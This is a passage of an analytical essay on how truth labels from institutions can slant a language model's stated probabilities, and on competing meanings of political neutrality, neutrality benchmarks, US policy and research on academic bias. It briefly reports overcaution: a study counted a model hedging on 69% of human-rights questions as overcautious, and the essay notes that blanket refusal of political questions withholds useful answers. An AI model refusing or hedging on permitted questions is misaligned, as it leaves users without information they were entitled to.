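A well-informed user can sometimes correct for such choices. A doctor who knows that a test produces too many false positives gives less weight to a positive result. Winsberg, partly in work with Biddle, argued that climate scientists can't do this for their models, because many people made the relevant choices over decades and the effects are hard to separate. Parker replied in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that this exaggerates the role of values, because modellers often choose for practical reasons,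 such as already having the computer code for one process and not for another.

Parker and Winsberg argue that modellers' priorities still affect the results. A national weather service cares more about rainfall at home than about conditions in Antarctica, and it simplifies its model accordingly. With other priorities, it would have calculated somewhat different probabilities from the same knowledge. Values do influence the results here, but they don't obviously slant them. Caring most about rainfall at home makes forecasts for Antarctica less accurate, but not consistently too warm or too cold.

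*Making Uncertainties Explicit* offers a sensible compromise, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and where scientists and decision-makers are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand those probabilities. It argues that climate science does not meet these conditions.

### What a model learns from an institution's labels

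Jeffrey's scientist calculates a probability from the evidence, but a model in truthfulness training mostly gets verdicts that an institution has already reached by applying its standard of proof.

Suppose a developer trains a model to state how likely a claim is to be true, and scores it with log loss, a standard penalty for stated probabilities. If the model states r, the penalty is −ln r when the label is "true" and −ln(1 − r) when it is "false". A confident mistake therefore costs much more than a hesitant one. If the institution labels a fraction q of similar claims "true", the average penalty is

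−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

The slope of this curve is (r − q) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest at r = q. Training pushes the model's stated probability toward the probability that the institution will call the claim true, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true.

The difference depends on two error rates. Let a be the rate at which the institution labels false claims "true", and b the rate at which it labels true claims "false". A "true" label is either a correct label on a true claim or a mistaken label on a false one, so

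q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which the error rates can vary from claim to claim.

Now suppose an institution is slightly too lenient with claims that favor its own side (a = 0.15, b = 0.05) and slightly too strict with claims that favor the other side (a = 0.05, b = 0.15). These figures are illustrative, and whether real institutions' errors are lopsided is a separate, empirical question. If the evidence leaves one claim of each kind at 50%, the model learns to state 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 55% for the claim that favors the institution's side and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 45% for the other.

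| Probability that the claim is true | Model's output, congenial claim | Model's output, other side's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% |

With these rates, the gap is always ten points. A user who accepts every claim the model rates as more likely than not will accept congenial claims if their real probability is above about 44%, but the other side's claims only if it is above about 56%. The user ends up applying the institution's double standard without seeing any of its verdicts.

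This requires the model to distinguish the two kinds of claim. If it couldn't, and each kind made up half of the training set, it would learn the average and state 50% for both. But a language model can often infer from a claim's subject and wording which side it favors.

Errors that are the same for both sides do not favour either, but they still distort the model's probabilities. If both error rates are 10% for every claim, the model assigns only 86% to a claim whose real probability is 95%. A user who accepts claims above 50% would still make the right decision, but one who requires 90% would wrongly reject the claim. Menon and colleagues prove that errors of this kind preserve only the 50% threshold.

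An institution can also produce lopsided labels while assessing the evidence perfectly and following Rudner's advice. Suppose a food regulator considers it nine times as bad to clear a dangerous additive as to ban a safe one. It will accept "this additive is safe" only above 90%, but "this additive is dangerous" above 10%. Given a hundred claims of each kind, all 80% likely to be true on the evidence, the regulator rejects every "safe" claim and accepts every "dangerous" one.

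This is a reasonable way to regulate food. But if a developer records these decisions as truth labels, the model learns to rate the "safe" claims near 0% and the "dangerous" ones near 100%, even though the evidence for each is equally good. Every claim within a group has the same label, so the labels don't show how probable the claims are.

A third label, such as FEVER's NotEnoughInfo, helps because the regulator can decline to accept a claim without calling it false. But the regulator's standard of proof still determines which claims get that label.

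### Calibration to labels and calibration to truth

A standard calibration test would not reveal the ten-point gap. The tester groups claims by the model's stated probability, then checks what fraction of each group is true. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that wrong labels in such a test change the measured accuracy but not the model's stated confidence. If the tester uses the same institution's labels, they shift the measured accuracy to 55% for the claims that the model learned to rate at 55%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated.

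More data doesn't remove the institution's bias, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often the institution says "true". Hanada and Futami show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) that neither more examples nor a majority vote among labellers generally removes the bias. They also warn that adjusting a model to agree better with its labellers can make it less well calibrated to the truth.

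Suppose the evidence in the minimum-wage debate gives a number of claims from each side a 50% chance of being true, and a model correctly rates them all at 50%. If the institution labels 55% of one side's claims true and 45% of the other's, a tester who checks each side separately against those labels will find that the model seems to underrate the first side's claims by five points and overrate the second's by five. Adjusting the model to match the labels would give it the institution's slant.

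Detecting the slant requires labels from another source, such as outcomes. If a model assigns a 55% probability to each of a thousand forecasts about wages or jobs, published statistics can later show how many came true, regardless of what the institution thought of them.

The tester still has to check each side's claims separately. In the example above, the claims the model rates at 55% include congenial claims with a real probability of 50% and claims from the other side with a real probability of 62.5%. If there are equally many of each, about 56% will be true, and a test that combines them will show almost no error.

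The alternative is an independent standard, such as a second group of assessors whose mistakes are unrelated to the first institution's. A tester who knew the institution's error rates could solve the formula for p, giving p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b), which turns both the 55% and the 45% back into 50%. But the tester can't work out those rates from a single institution's labels. If the institution calls 55% of a group of claims true, it may be accepting too many, or 55% of them may be true.

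Hanada and Futami show that a tester can estimate the rates from three or more informative labellers, or from two if the tester can also split the claims into groups with different proportions of true ones. The labellers' mistakes must be independent among true claims and among false claims, and the error rates must not depend on the model's score. Fact-checkers with the same political leaning would probably violate the first condition because they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the tester would then take their agreement for accuracy.

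*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) estimates error rates from "perfect examples", cases whose correct label is certain. If a model trained on an institution's labels assigns only 95% probability to a claim that is certainly true, that suggests the institution labels 5% of true claims "false". This works only if the institution is equally error-prone on easy and contested claims, and a fact-checker that is always right about the boiling point of water may still make errors about the effects of immigration.

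*LWCal* (2026) advises developers to treat the labels in a calibration test as varying in reliability. Its method gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own score. That could help with random mistakes in the labels, but if the model has already learned an institution's slant, the labels given less weight may be the correct ones.

Checking claims against outcomes avoids this circularity, but it settles only some claims. Next year's statistics will show whether youth employment fell after a minimum-wage rise, but not, by themselves, whether the rise caused the fall. A developer who wants a label for the causal claim will usually have to ask an institution again.

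## What viewpoint neutrality means and when it conflicts with accuracy

A developer who can't check a contested claim against outcomes may look for a slant more directly, by asking whether the model is neutral between the two sides. Viewpoint neutrality means not favouring one side of a value dispute. People who want it from AI have at least five different things in mind, and only some of them can conflict with accuracy:

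- Neutral intent: nobody built the model to help one side.
- Mirrored treatment: if a user swaps the two sides in a request, the answer is just as thorough, helpful and polite.
- Equal approval: people on both sides like the answer equally.
- Proportional space: each position gets attention in proportion to the evidence or expert support for it.
- Silence on values: the model reports facts but takes no position on what is good or what anybody should do.

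A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. If developers with no political aims train a model on labels from a slanted institution, the model passes the test of neutral intent, but people with opposing views may still dislike its answers.

### Five meanings applied to three questions

It is settled that vaccines do not cause autism, though KFF's polling found that Republican parents are more likely than others to doubt this. Researchers still dispute the empirical question of whether raising the minimum wage reduces youth employment. Whether abortion should be legal is mainly a value dispute, because people can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the law.

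| Meaning | Vaccines and autism | Minimum wage and jobs | Abortion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral intent | Say no | Report the evidence | Give any answer not meant to help a side |
| Mirrored treatment | Say no, but perhaps write equally good essays for both sides | Apply one standard of proof to both sides' studies | Argue either side equally well on request |
| Equal approval | Hedge, if no true answer pleases both sides equally | Describe the dispute in terms both sides accept | Give each side's best case |
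| Proportional space | Say no, and give the contrary view little or no room | Give better-supported estimates more room | Unclear, because evidence alone can't set the proportions |
| Silence on values | Say no | Report the evidence | Take no side |

Equal approval can require false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. Suppose 90% of one party's voters and 40% of the other's approve of the answer "No, vaccines don't cause autism", while 60% of each approve of "Scientists are still divided". A model optimized for equal approval will give the second answer, which is false. It could avoid this by finding a true answer that both sides like as much as the false one, perhaps one that explains how the studies worked and why parents worry, but there may be no such answer.

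Whether treating left and right alike conflicts with accuracy depends on whether the tester compares the model's methods or its answers. A model that uses CSIS's database and definitions to count deaths from political violence applies the same method to both sides, even though it reports far more deaths from right-wing attacks. A tester who expects the two answers to be equally unflattering will call this bias.

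Requests for one-sided essays are harder to handle neutrally. If a model writes a persuasive essay arguing that vaccines don't cause autism, strict mirroring requires it to write an equally persuasive one arguing that they do. The developer can reply that the model is only following instructions, not asserting anything, but somebody who later finds the essay on a website won't know it was written on request. Refusing both requests would treat the two sides equally, but it would also withhold an accurate and useful essay.

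The other three meanings never require a model to say anything false, but each has a weakness. Neutral intent rules out very little, because truthfulness training could import values without anyone intending it. A model could have every value leaning described in the argument's four premises and still count as neutral in this sense.

Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence protects accuracy best if the proportions are right. Wikipedia's due-weight rule is a version of this approach. But someone has to judge how strong the evidence is, and a developer will usually defer to the same institutions that supplied the truth labels. If those institutions demand more proof from one side, that side will also get less space, so the approach offers little protection against imported values.

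Keeping a model silent on values works only if the developer can separate values from facts. If the model declines to answer whenever a subject is politically sensitive, a parent who asks about vaccines learns nothing. The model would still be truthful but no longer very useful as a source of information.

Neutrality conflicts with accuracy mostly when developers apply a standard suited to value disputes to factual ones. They can avoid much of this conflict by sorting the questions first, but the sorting also depends on trusted sources. A developer who relied on the CDC would have treated whether vaccines cause autism as a settled question until November 2025 and as an open one afterwards, although the evidence had not changed.

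### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be neutral, but that developers can approximate neutrality. If so, the choice among these meanings still matters.

They argue, in part, that neutrality is a position because it rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political views too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. For instance, a country that stays out of a war between a strong neighbour and a weak one in effect helps the strong one.

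Even if a model were neutral, they add, nobody could confirm it, because observers can't fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer. There are technical obstacles too. The training data and ratings come from people with biases, and because a model's answers vary randomly, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer.

These arguments are weaker than the title suggests. A referee who believes in the rules of football isn't neutral about them but can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. The point about moderates refutes only the idea that neutrality means taking the middle position, which none of the five meanings requires.

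The argument about inaction is stronger. If a model declines to say whether abortion should be legal, it leaves the law as it is, and in any given country one side prefers that. So a model can't be neutral in all its effects, though it might still treat mirrored requests alike or win equal approval, both of which testers can measure. The argument as a whole shows that no model can be neutral in every sense at once, or perfectly neutral in every answer. One model can still be much more neutral than another, as Fisher and colleagues also conclude, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

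They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. A model can refuse a question, sidestep it by saying something related, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. A developer can make the system answer all users alike, have it mirror each user's leanings, or publish an account of its biases. Society can rely on many systems with different biases, much as it relies on many newspapers.

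Fisher and colleagues compare these methods on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, but not on accuracy. Adding accuracy changes the comparison. Answering all users alike does no harm to accuracy, because whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on who is asking. Mirroring the user is much worse, because if it extends to factual beliefs, a parent who suspects that vaccines cause autism will be told that they do.

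Relying on many systems has a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues formally define this kind of neutrality as a spread of answers, across all the systems in use, that exceeds some threshold. Taken literally, this would require some systems to be wrong about vaccines, so the definition makes sense only for questions without a settled answer.

An answer can be slanted even when it avoids taking a position. In one example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%. The reply is true, but a reader may take it as an endorsement of 30%.

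Fisher and colleagues recognize the danger of false balance, which they call "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of the available training data may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a developer who insists on equal amounts from each side may have to include misinformation. This difference would also explain why a developer who selects only for quality could unintentionally end up with a lopsided collection.

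### What the neutrality tests measure

The largest test so far, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures equal approval. It defines the neutral answer in two steps. The first step discards an answer if one side likes an alternative more and the other side likes that alternative at least as much. The remaining answers form a Pareto frontier. The second step selects the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

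The researchers chose 20 divisive American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and took ten questions about each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily loaded. Five models gave their normal answers to all 200 questions. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also wrote three other answers to each question. Two of these each argued for one side, and the third was balanced, with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 American participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

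| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, liberals liked every model's answers more than conservatives did, except Grok's, which the two sides liked almost equally. But both sides liked the balanced answer better than Grok's, and Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answer reached the frontier on 17 issues and was the most neutral of the eight answers on 12.

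People's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below their approval of one written for their own side, but the gap was much larger on some issues, such as 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to hearing both sides on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

The results also varied a lot by topic, which the averages don't show. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most models' normal answers pleased conservatives more than liberals. People's opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were otherwise liberal or conservative, so a test that measures only left-right differences could miss a slant on those subjects.

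This is good evidence that a model can discuss value disputes in a way that both sides accept. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because the study didn't measure whether the answers' factual claims were true. Stray and colleagues chose questions such as "do you favor carbon taxes?" over questions such as "is climate change occurring?". They expect that equal approval would favour factual answers anyway, since each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave this to future research.

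The expectation seems too hopeful for settled facts that one party disputes, because part of the audience wants to hear the misleading claim and only the other side objects. Equal approval also gives both sides the same weight, however small one of them is. This protects a minority on abortion, but on a factual question it gives a small group that rejects the evidence as much influence as everyone else combined.

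Ratings of fairness are also a poor substitute for fact-checking. Participants' ratings of an answer's fairness and bias were closely related to their overall approval and their trust in the model. Stray and colleagues compare this to earlier research on news, in which readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness and completeness rose and fell together. If people mostly form a single overall impression, asking whether an answer is accurate will mostly show whether they liked it.

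They also rejected defining a neutral model as one that never changes anybody's political views. Such a model would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

Other tests use different standards. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which people judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. The experiment measures perceived slant, so a model could do well by refusing to answer. A benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 1,208 participants, measures what share of the mainstream viewpoints an answer includes. Lengthening an answer never lowers its score, and an answer gets credit for covering a view regardless of how much evidence supports it. The benchmark is therefore closer to giving every view some space than to giving views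 proportional space.

AI companies run their own tests. Anthropic's, from November 2025, tests mirrored treatment by giving a model pairs of requests that differ in political side and having a language model compare the answers. OpenAI's, from October 2025, tests both silence on values and mirrored treatment. A language model grades answers to questions with various slants, partly on whether the tested model voices its own political opinions and partly on whether it covers one side more fully. Stray and colleagues object that these tests consider only American liberal–conservative slant, don't ask people to rate the answers, and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias".

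A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model would score on the others. For example, a model that refuses every political question treats both sides alike and takes no position on values, but it covers no viewpoints and would probably frustrate its users.

### Borrowed standards of neutrality

A tester can define neutrality differently for different types of question if no single definition suits them all. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flowchart that experts designed for Forum AI, a company that evaluates other companies' models. It sorts each request by type before the answer is judged. If the user asks for one side's case, the model should make it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. If the question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If the question is about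 what somebody should do, the model should give a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. The rules also forbid presenting weakly supported claims as equal to strongly supported ones.

This is a sensible design, because it applies mirrored treatment where a user wants advocacy and proportional space where the dispute is about facts. Experts could also apply it fairly consistently. Two experts separately judged whether about 160 answers were neutral, and their agreement scored 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on which way the non-neutral answers leaned was 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The researchers also built an automated judge to copy the experts, and it scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching the experts' final verdicts on neutrality.

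But Goldfarb and colleagues write that the rules closely mirror the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news outlets. These are largely the same kinds of institution that supply truth labels. If P2 is right and those institutions lean, their idea of neutral wording may lean too, and a model that has absorbed their leaning would then pass the test. Calibration tests that reuse an institution's own labels would also miss that institution's leaning.

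The company's related test of source quality penalises state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, but not broadcasters that its experts consider publicly funded and independent, such as the BBC and the American networks NPR and PBS. Most journalists would agree with that distinction, but many American conservatives think NPR and PBS lean left.

Goldfarb and colleagues have a bipartisan advisory board and choose experts with varied backgrounds, which should help. They acknowledge that experts can agree and still be wrong, and that they don't yet know whether a different panel would reach different verdicts. Repeating the test with a second panel, chosen by people who distrust the first, would be a good way to find out.

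Fisher and colleagues borrowed a standard more obviously. To test models, they wrote 48 statements based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that models should answer questions about them directly, without trying to be neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints on 69% of these questions, which they counted as overcautious. Many readers will agree with them, but the declaration is a statement of values, and treating it as settled because it is widely accepted is not neutral between everybody's values.

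### US policy asks for accuracy and neutrality together

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memo M-26-04 to write both requirements into their contracts.

Much of the order's neutrality requirement is about intent, since it bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them. Read this way, it is compatible with the truth-seeking requirement. But the order also gives examples of ideas it opposes, including critical race theory, systemic racism and unconscious bias, according to *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Unconscious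 bias is partly an empirical subject, because psychologists can test whether people have biases they are unaware of and whether such biases affect their behaviour. If the evidence supported some claim about unconscious bias, a truth-seeking model would have to say so, and an official who treats the whole idea as ideology might mark the answer as a breach of neutrality.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed applying a similar idea to private customers. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which AI companies could break the law against deceptive business practices if they distort answers for ideological reasons they don't disclose (FTC, 2026).

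In its draft policy statement, the FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can, and that customers rely on this. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the draft states that people accept more than 90% of AI outputs without checking the facts. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal misleads its customers. One example in the draft, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a developer who distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

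Ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts that result from the technology's limits, generally wouldn't count. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could also protect itself with a disclosure, if it were prominent enough to change what customers expect. The draft also argues that Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes, may push them to alter accurate answers, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

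This again mostly requires neutral intent, so a slant that a model absorbed by accident from its truth labels would probably not violate it. It is less clear how it would apply to a developer who knew about the slant and kept using the labels because they were otherwise the most accurate available.

Some commenters partly supported the proposal. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers' goals differed materially from what users would expect. But it objected that parts of the draft depart from the FTC's usual legal framework.

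The critics' main legal objection is that the FTC can't judge whether an answer is neutral without judging speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall that in 2004 the agency's chairman declined to act on a petition against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", saying he couldn't assess it without assessing the news itself. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that correcting a perceived slant in private speech is "no job for government".

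Public Knowledge and its partners add a technical objection. A base model only imitates text, and developers have to make choices to turn it into anything useful, so there is no truthful original to return to. Yet the December 2025 order behind the proposal refers to the "truthful outputs of AI models", as if a model started out truthful and developers then interfered. The groups also call accuracy "incoherent" as a standard for a language model's overall behaviour, though they accept that individual factual claims can be accurate or inaccurate.

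That concession leaves room for a narrower rule. If a company advertised accuracy while secretly instructing its model to understate deaths from one side's political violence, an investigator could compare the instruction with the figures without needing a theory of neutrality. The draft is broader. Szóka and colleagues quote a footnote in it that refers to companies' claims of "accuracy and neutrality" together and says that the line defining bias "may be difficult to draw".

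The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Removing bias often improves accuracy. If a hiring program underrates women who would do the job well, correcting that error makes its predictions better. In other cases the two goals conflict, for instance if a developer alters an accurate historical answer to make it more inclusive.

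At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. If the agency adopts it, the policy's effect will depend largely on whose account of the facts the commissioners use. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. A commission that used the CDC's revised website as its standard could accuse a developer of suppressing accuracy because the developer's model correctly says that vaccines don't cause autism.

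## Whether trusted institutions lean, and whether it distorts their facts

Arguments about biased institutions often confuse how an institution's members vote with whether their politics change what it publishes as fact. The first bears on P2, the premise that trusted institutions lean, and the second on P3, the premise that the leaning affects their facts. A coroner's politics shouldn't change her count of the dead. To show that they do, a critic has to find errors in the counts, because coroners could vote Democrat whether or not their politics affected their counts.

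### The politics of academics and journalists

American social scientists lean heavily to the left. *Political Bias in the Social Sciences* (Honeycutt and Jussim, 2023) cites a 2021 study of party registration among more than 12,000 professors at highly ranked US universities and colleges. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 3 to 1 in economics, 27 to 1 in sociology and 42 to 1 in anthropology.

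American journalists lean the same way. When Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit surveyed 1,600 of them in 2022, about 36% called themselves Democrats and 3% Republicans. Just over half said they were independents, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

Some expert groups are more politically balanced. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys from 2006 and 2007 that found about as many conservatives as liberals in engineering, computer science, business and the health sciences. So a developer who takes labels about vaccines from medical researchers and labels about racism from sociologists is probably deferring to groups with quite different politics.

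The lean also changes over time. In the 1920s, American psychology professors were as likely to report voting Republican as Democrat. By 2006, Democrats among them outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1.

How far a group leans depends on where one puts the centre. In a commentary whose abstract appears in *Political diversity in social psychology* (Crawford, 2015), Hilbig and Moshagen argue that American Democrats are moderates by world standards, so a surplus of Democrats doesn't show a leftward bias. That is a fair warning to a developer with users in many countries, but it won't reassure an American conservative whose chatbot learned about American disputes from American Democrats. For Europe, *Are universities left‐wing bastions?* (2019) separates two claims that critics often merge: that professors are on average further left than the public, and that they all think alike.

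Honeycutt and Jussim argue that scientists' politics do no harm if the topic isn't political, if a field has enough dissenters to catch the majority's mistakes, or if its norms reliably remove bad claims. They guess that problems start when one side outnumbers the other by about 3 to 1, but admit they have no data for this figure. The first condition matters most for truth labels, because many of them concern nonpolitical subjects like radioactive decay or a singer's nationality. P2 can be true of an institution without affecting those labels.

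### How a lean could affect research

Duarte and colleagues make the best-known case that a politically one-sided field produces worse science. Of the six authors, one was liberal, one centrist and two libertarian, and none identified as conservative. They argue that liberal values can become part of a field's theories and measurements, and that researchers avoid topics whose results might be unwelcome and misdescribe both conservatives and liberals.

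Their clearest example is a 2010 study of why people deny "environmental realities". People scored higher on denial if they agreed that there are "plenty of natural resources" for those who learn how to use them. But nobody had defined "plenty", and scholars disagree about the underlying question, so there was no established fact to deny. Duarte and colleagues suggest that it would be just as unjustified to say that people who disagree with such optimistic statements are in denial about human creativity.

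The study's data could all be accurate even though the word "denial" is slanted, as "liberated" was when used for a disputed military entry. If a developer turned the finding into a truth label, the model would learn that a certain kind of optimism is a refusal to face reality.

Duarte and colleagues worry that a field may fail to converge on the truth if nobody in it frames the question differently. They don't claim that most studies are flawed, even on political subjects. According to Crawford, none of the commentators disputed that a lack of political diversity can in principle distort a field's conclusions. The commentators disagreed more about the remedy. Gelman and Gross, for instance, had seen no evidence that social science fields with more politically mixed staff generally produce better research.

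A few examples can't show how common such slants are, since a critic will pick the worst ones. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* describes a broader check. Thousands of raters read social psychology abstracts without knowing which ones a critic would have picked. The resulting 2018 paper found that the abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often treated conservatism as the thing to be explained. Scientists who forecast the results got both directions right but overestimated the differences. The first difference doesn't prove error, because a negative description can be accurate. The second is easier to read as a slant in the questions researchers ask.

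Experiments on peer review test for a double standard more directly. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In a classic study, psychologists reviewed a paper about the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The methods were the same for every reviewer, but the results showed the activists to be either better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists were better off. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

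The experimenters chose at random who saw which conclusion, so differences between the studies can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that reviewers sometimes require less proof for results they like. It doesn't show how often this changes what journals publish, because editors usually consult several reviewers and have other reasons to accept or reject a paper.

### Whether slanted findings fail more often

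If reviewers go easier on liberal findings, more of those findings might be wrong, and fewer should hold up when another team repeats the study. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 194 psychology articles that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Doctoral students, and then a politically mixed online sample of Americans, read the abstracts and rated whether each finding suited liberals or conservatives.

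Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, regardless of the rater's own politics. There was modest evidence that strongly slanted findings, whether liberal or conservative, replicated less well. The team chose its analysis in advance and included people who expected different results, among them Crawford, who co-wrote the 2015 article on political diversity.

In *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* (Scientific American), Reinero and Van Bavel gave much of the credit to peer review, in which several experts criticise a paper independently and often without knowing who wrote it. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewing experiments and with the fact that only about half of psychology findings replicate.

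The study's bigger weakness is that few of the 194 articles had any political slant. Honeycutt and Jussim calculated from the published percentages that the doctoral students classed about 20 as liberal and four as conservative, while the online sample classed about six as liberal and four as conservative. With only four conservative studies, one more failure lowers their replication rate by 25 percentage points, so even a large difference could have gone unnoticed. Some of the slanted studies were also barely political. For example, one classed as liberal reported that reading literary fiction helps people understand other minds.

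Honeycutt and Jussim nevertheless think the conclusion is probably right. They say scholars of political bias had never predicted a difference in replication, because so many other things, including journals' preference for dramatic results, affect whether a finding holds up. They expect bias to affect which questions researchers ask, how they interpret the answers and which findings they cite.

In the denial example, another team could repeat the study, get the same numbers and reproduce the same misleading label. Replication therefore tests the strong form of P3 (a lean leads institutions to publish falsehoods) much better than the weak form (a lean affects their wording and choice of facts). Reinero and colleagues provide some evidence against the strong form, though less than the figure of 194 articles suggests.

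### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Borjas and Breznau looked for political influence at an earlier stage, when researchers decide how to analyse their data. They reused an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

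The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for the programmes.

| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.019 |
| Positive and statistically significant | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Negative and statistically significant | 2.8% | 11.9% |

Most estimates from both groups were close to zero. The two averages differed by 0.033, but by 0.085 after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. The adjusted difference was as large as the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

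About two-thirds of the adjusted gap came from combinations of five choices, such as whether to count the immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year, and which countries to include. Any of these choices can be reasonable. Other participants reviewed each team's methods without seeing the results, and on average they rated the moderate teams higher than either the pro- or anti-immigration teams.

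If this is right, researchers can lean towards a conclusion without faking anything, and a fact-checker may find no mistake in the finished paper. But Borjas and Breznau list serious limits. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, political views weren't randomly assigned, and the experiment wasn't designed to test for political bias.

The result may not hold up. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but argued that they depend on an error in how Borjas and Breznau coded the data. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with similar backgrounds. Four teams were each the only one in their category, so the adjustment in effect dropped their 80 estimates, which went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to bring those teams back in, the effect was no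 longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were the original analysis and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), where they denied that there was a coding error and stood by their conclusions. They had also run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser test of significance. So two pairs of researchers analysed the same data hundreds of times and reached opposite conclusions, each after choosing which versions to count as reasonable.

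The study is weak evidence that politics affects results, since the gap is small before adjustment and depends on disputed choices after adjustment. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should want. As a reader of the Substack article pointed out, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

The original experiment establishes that competent teams can get very different answers from one dataset. An institution reporting the effect of immigration can therefore choose among many defensible estimates, and that choice alone could make P3 true, even if the researchers who produced the estimates had no political motive.

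### When accurate sources look partisan

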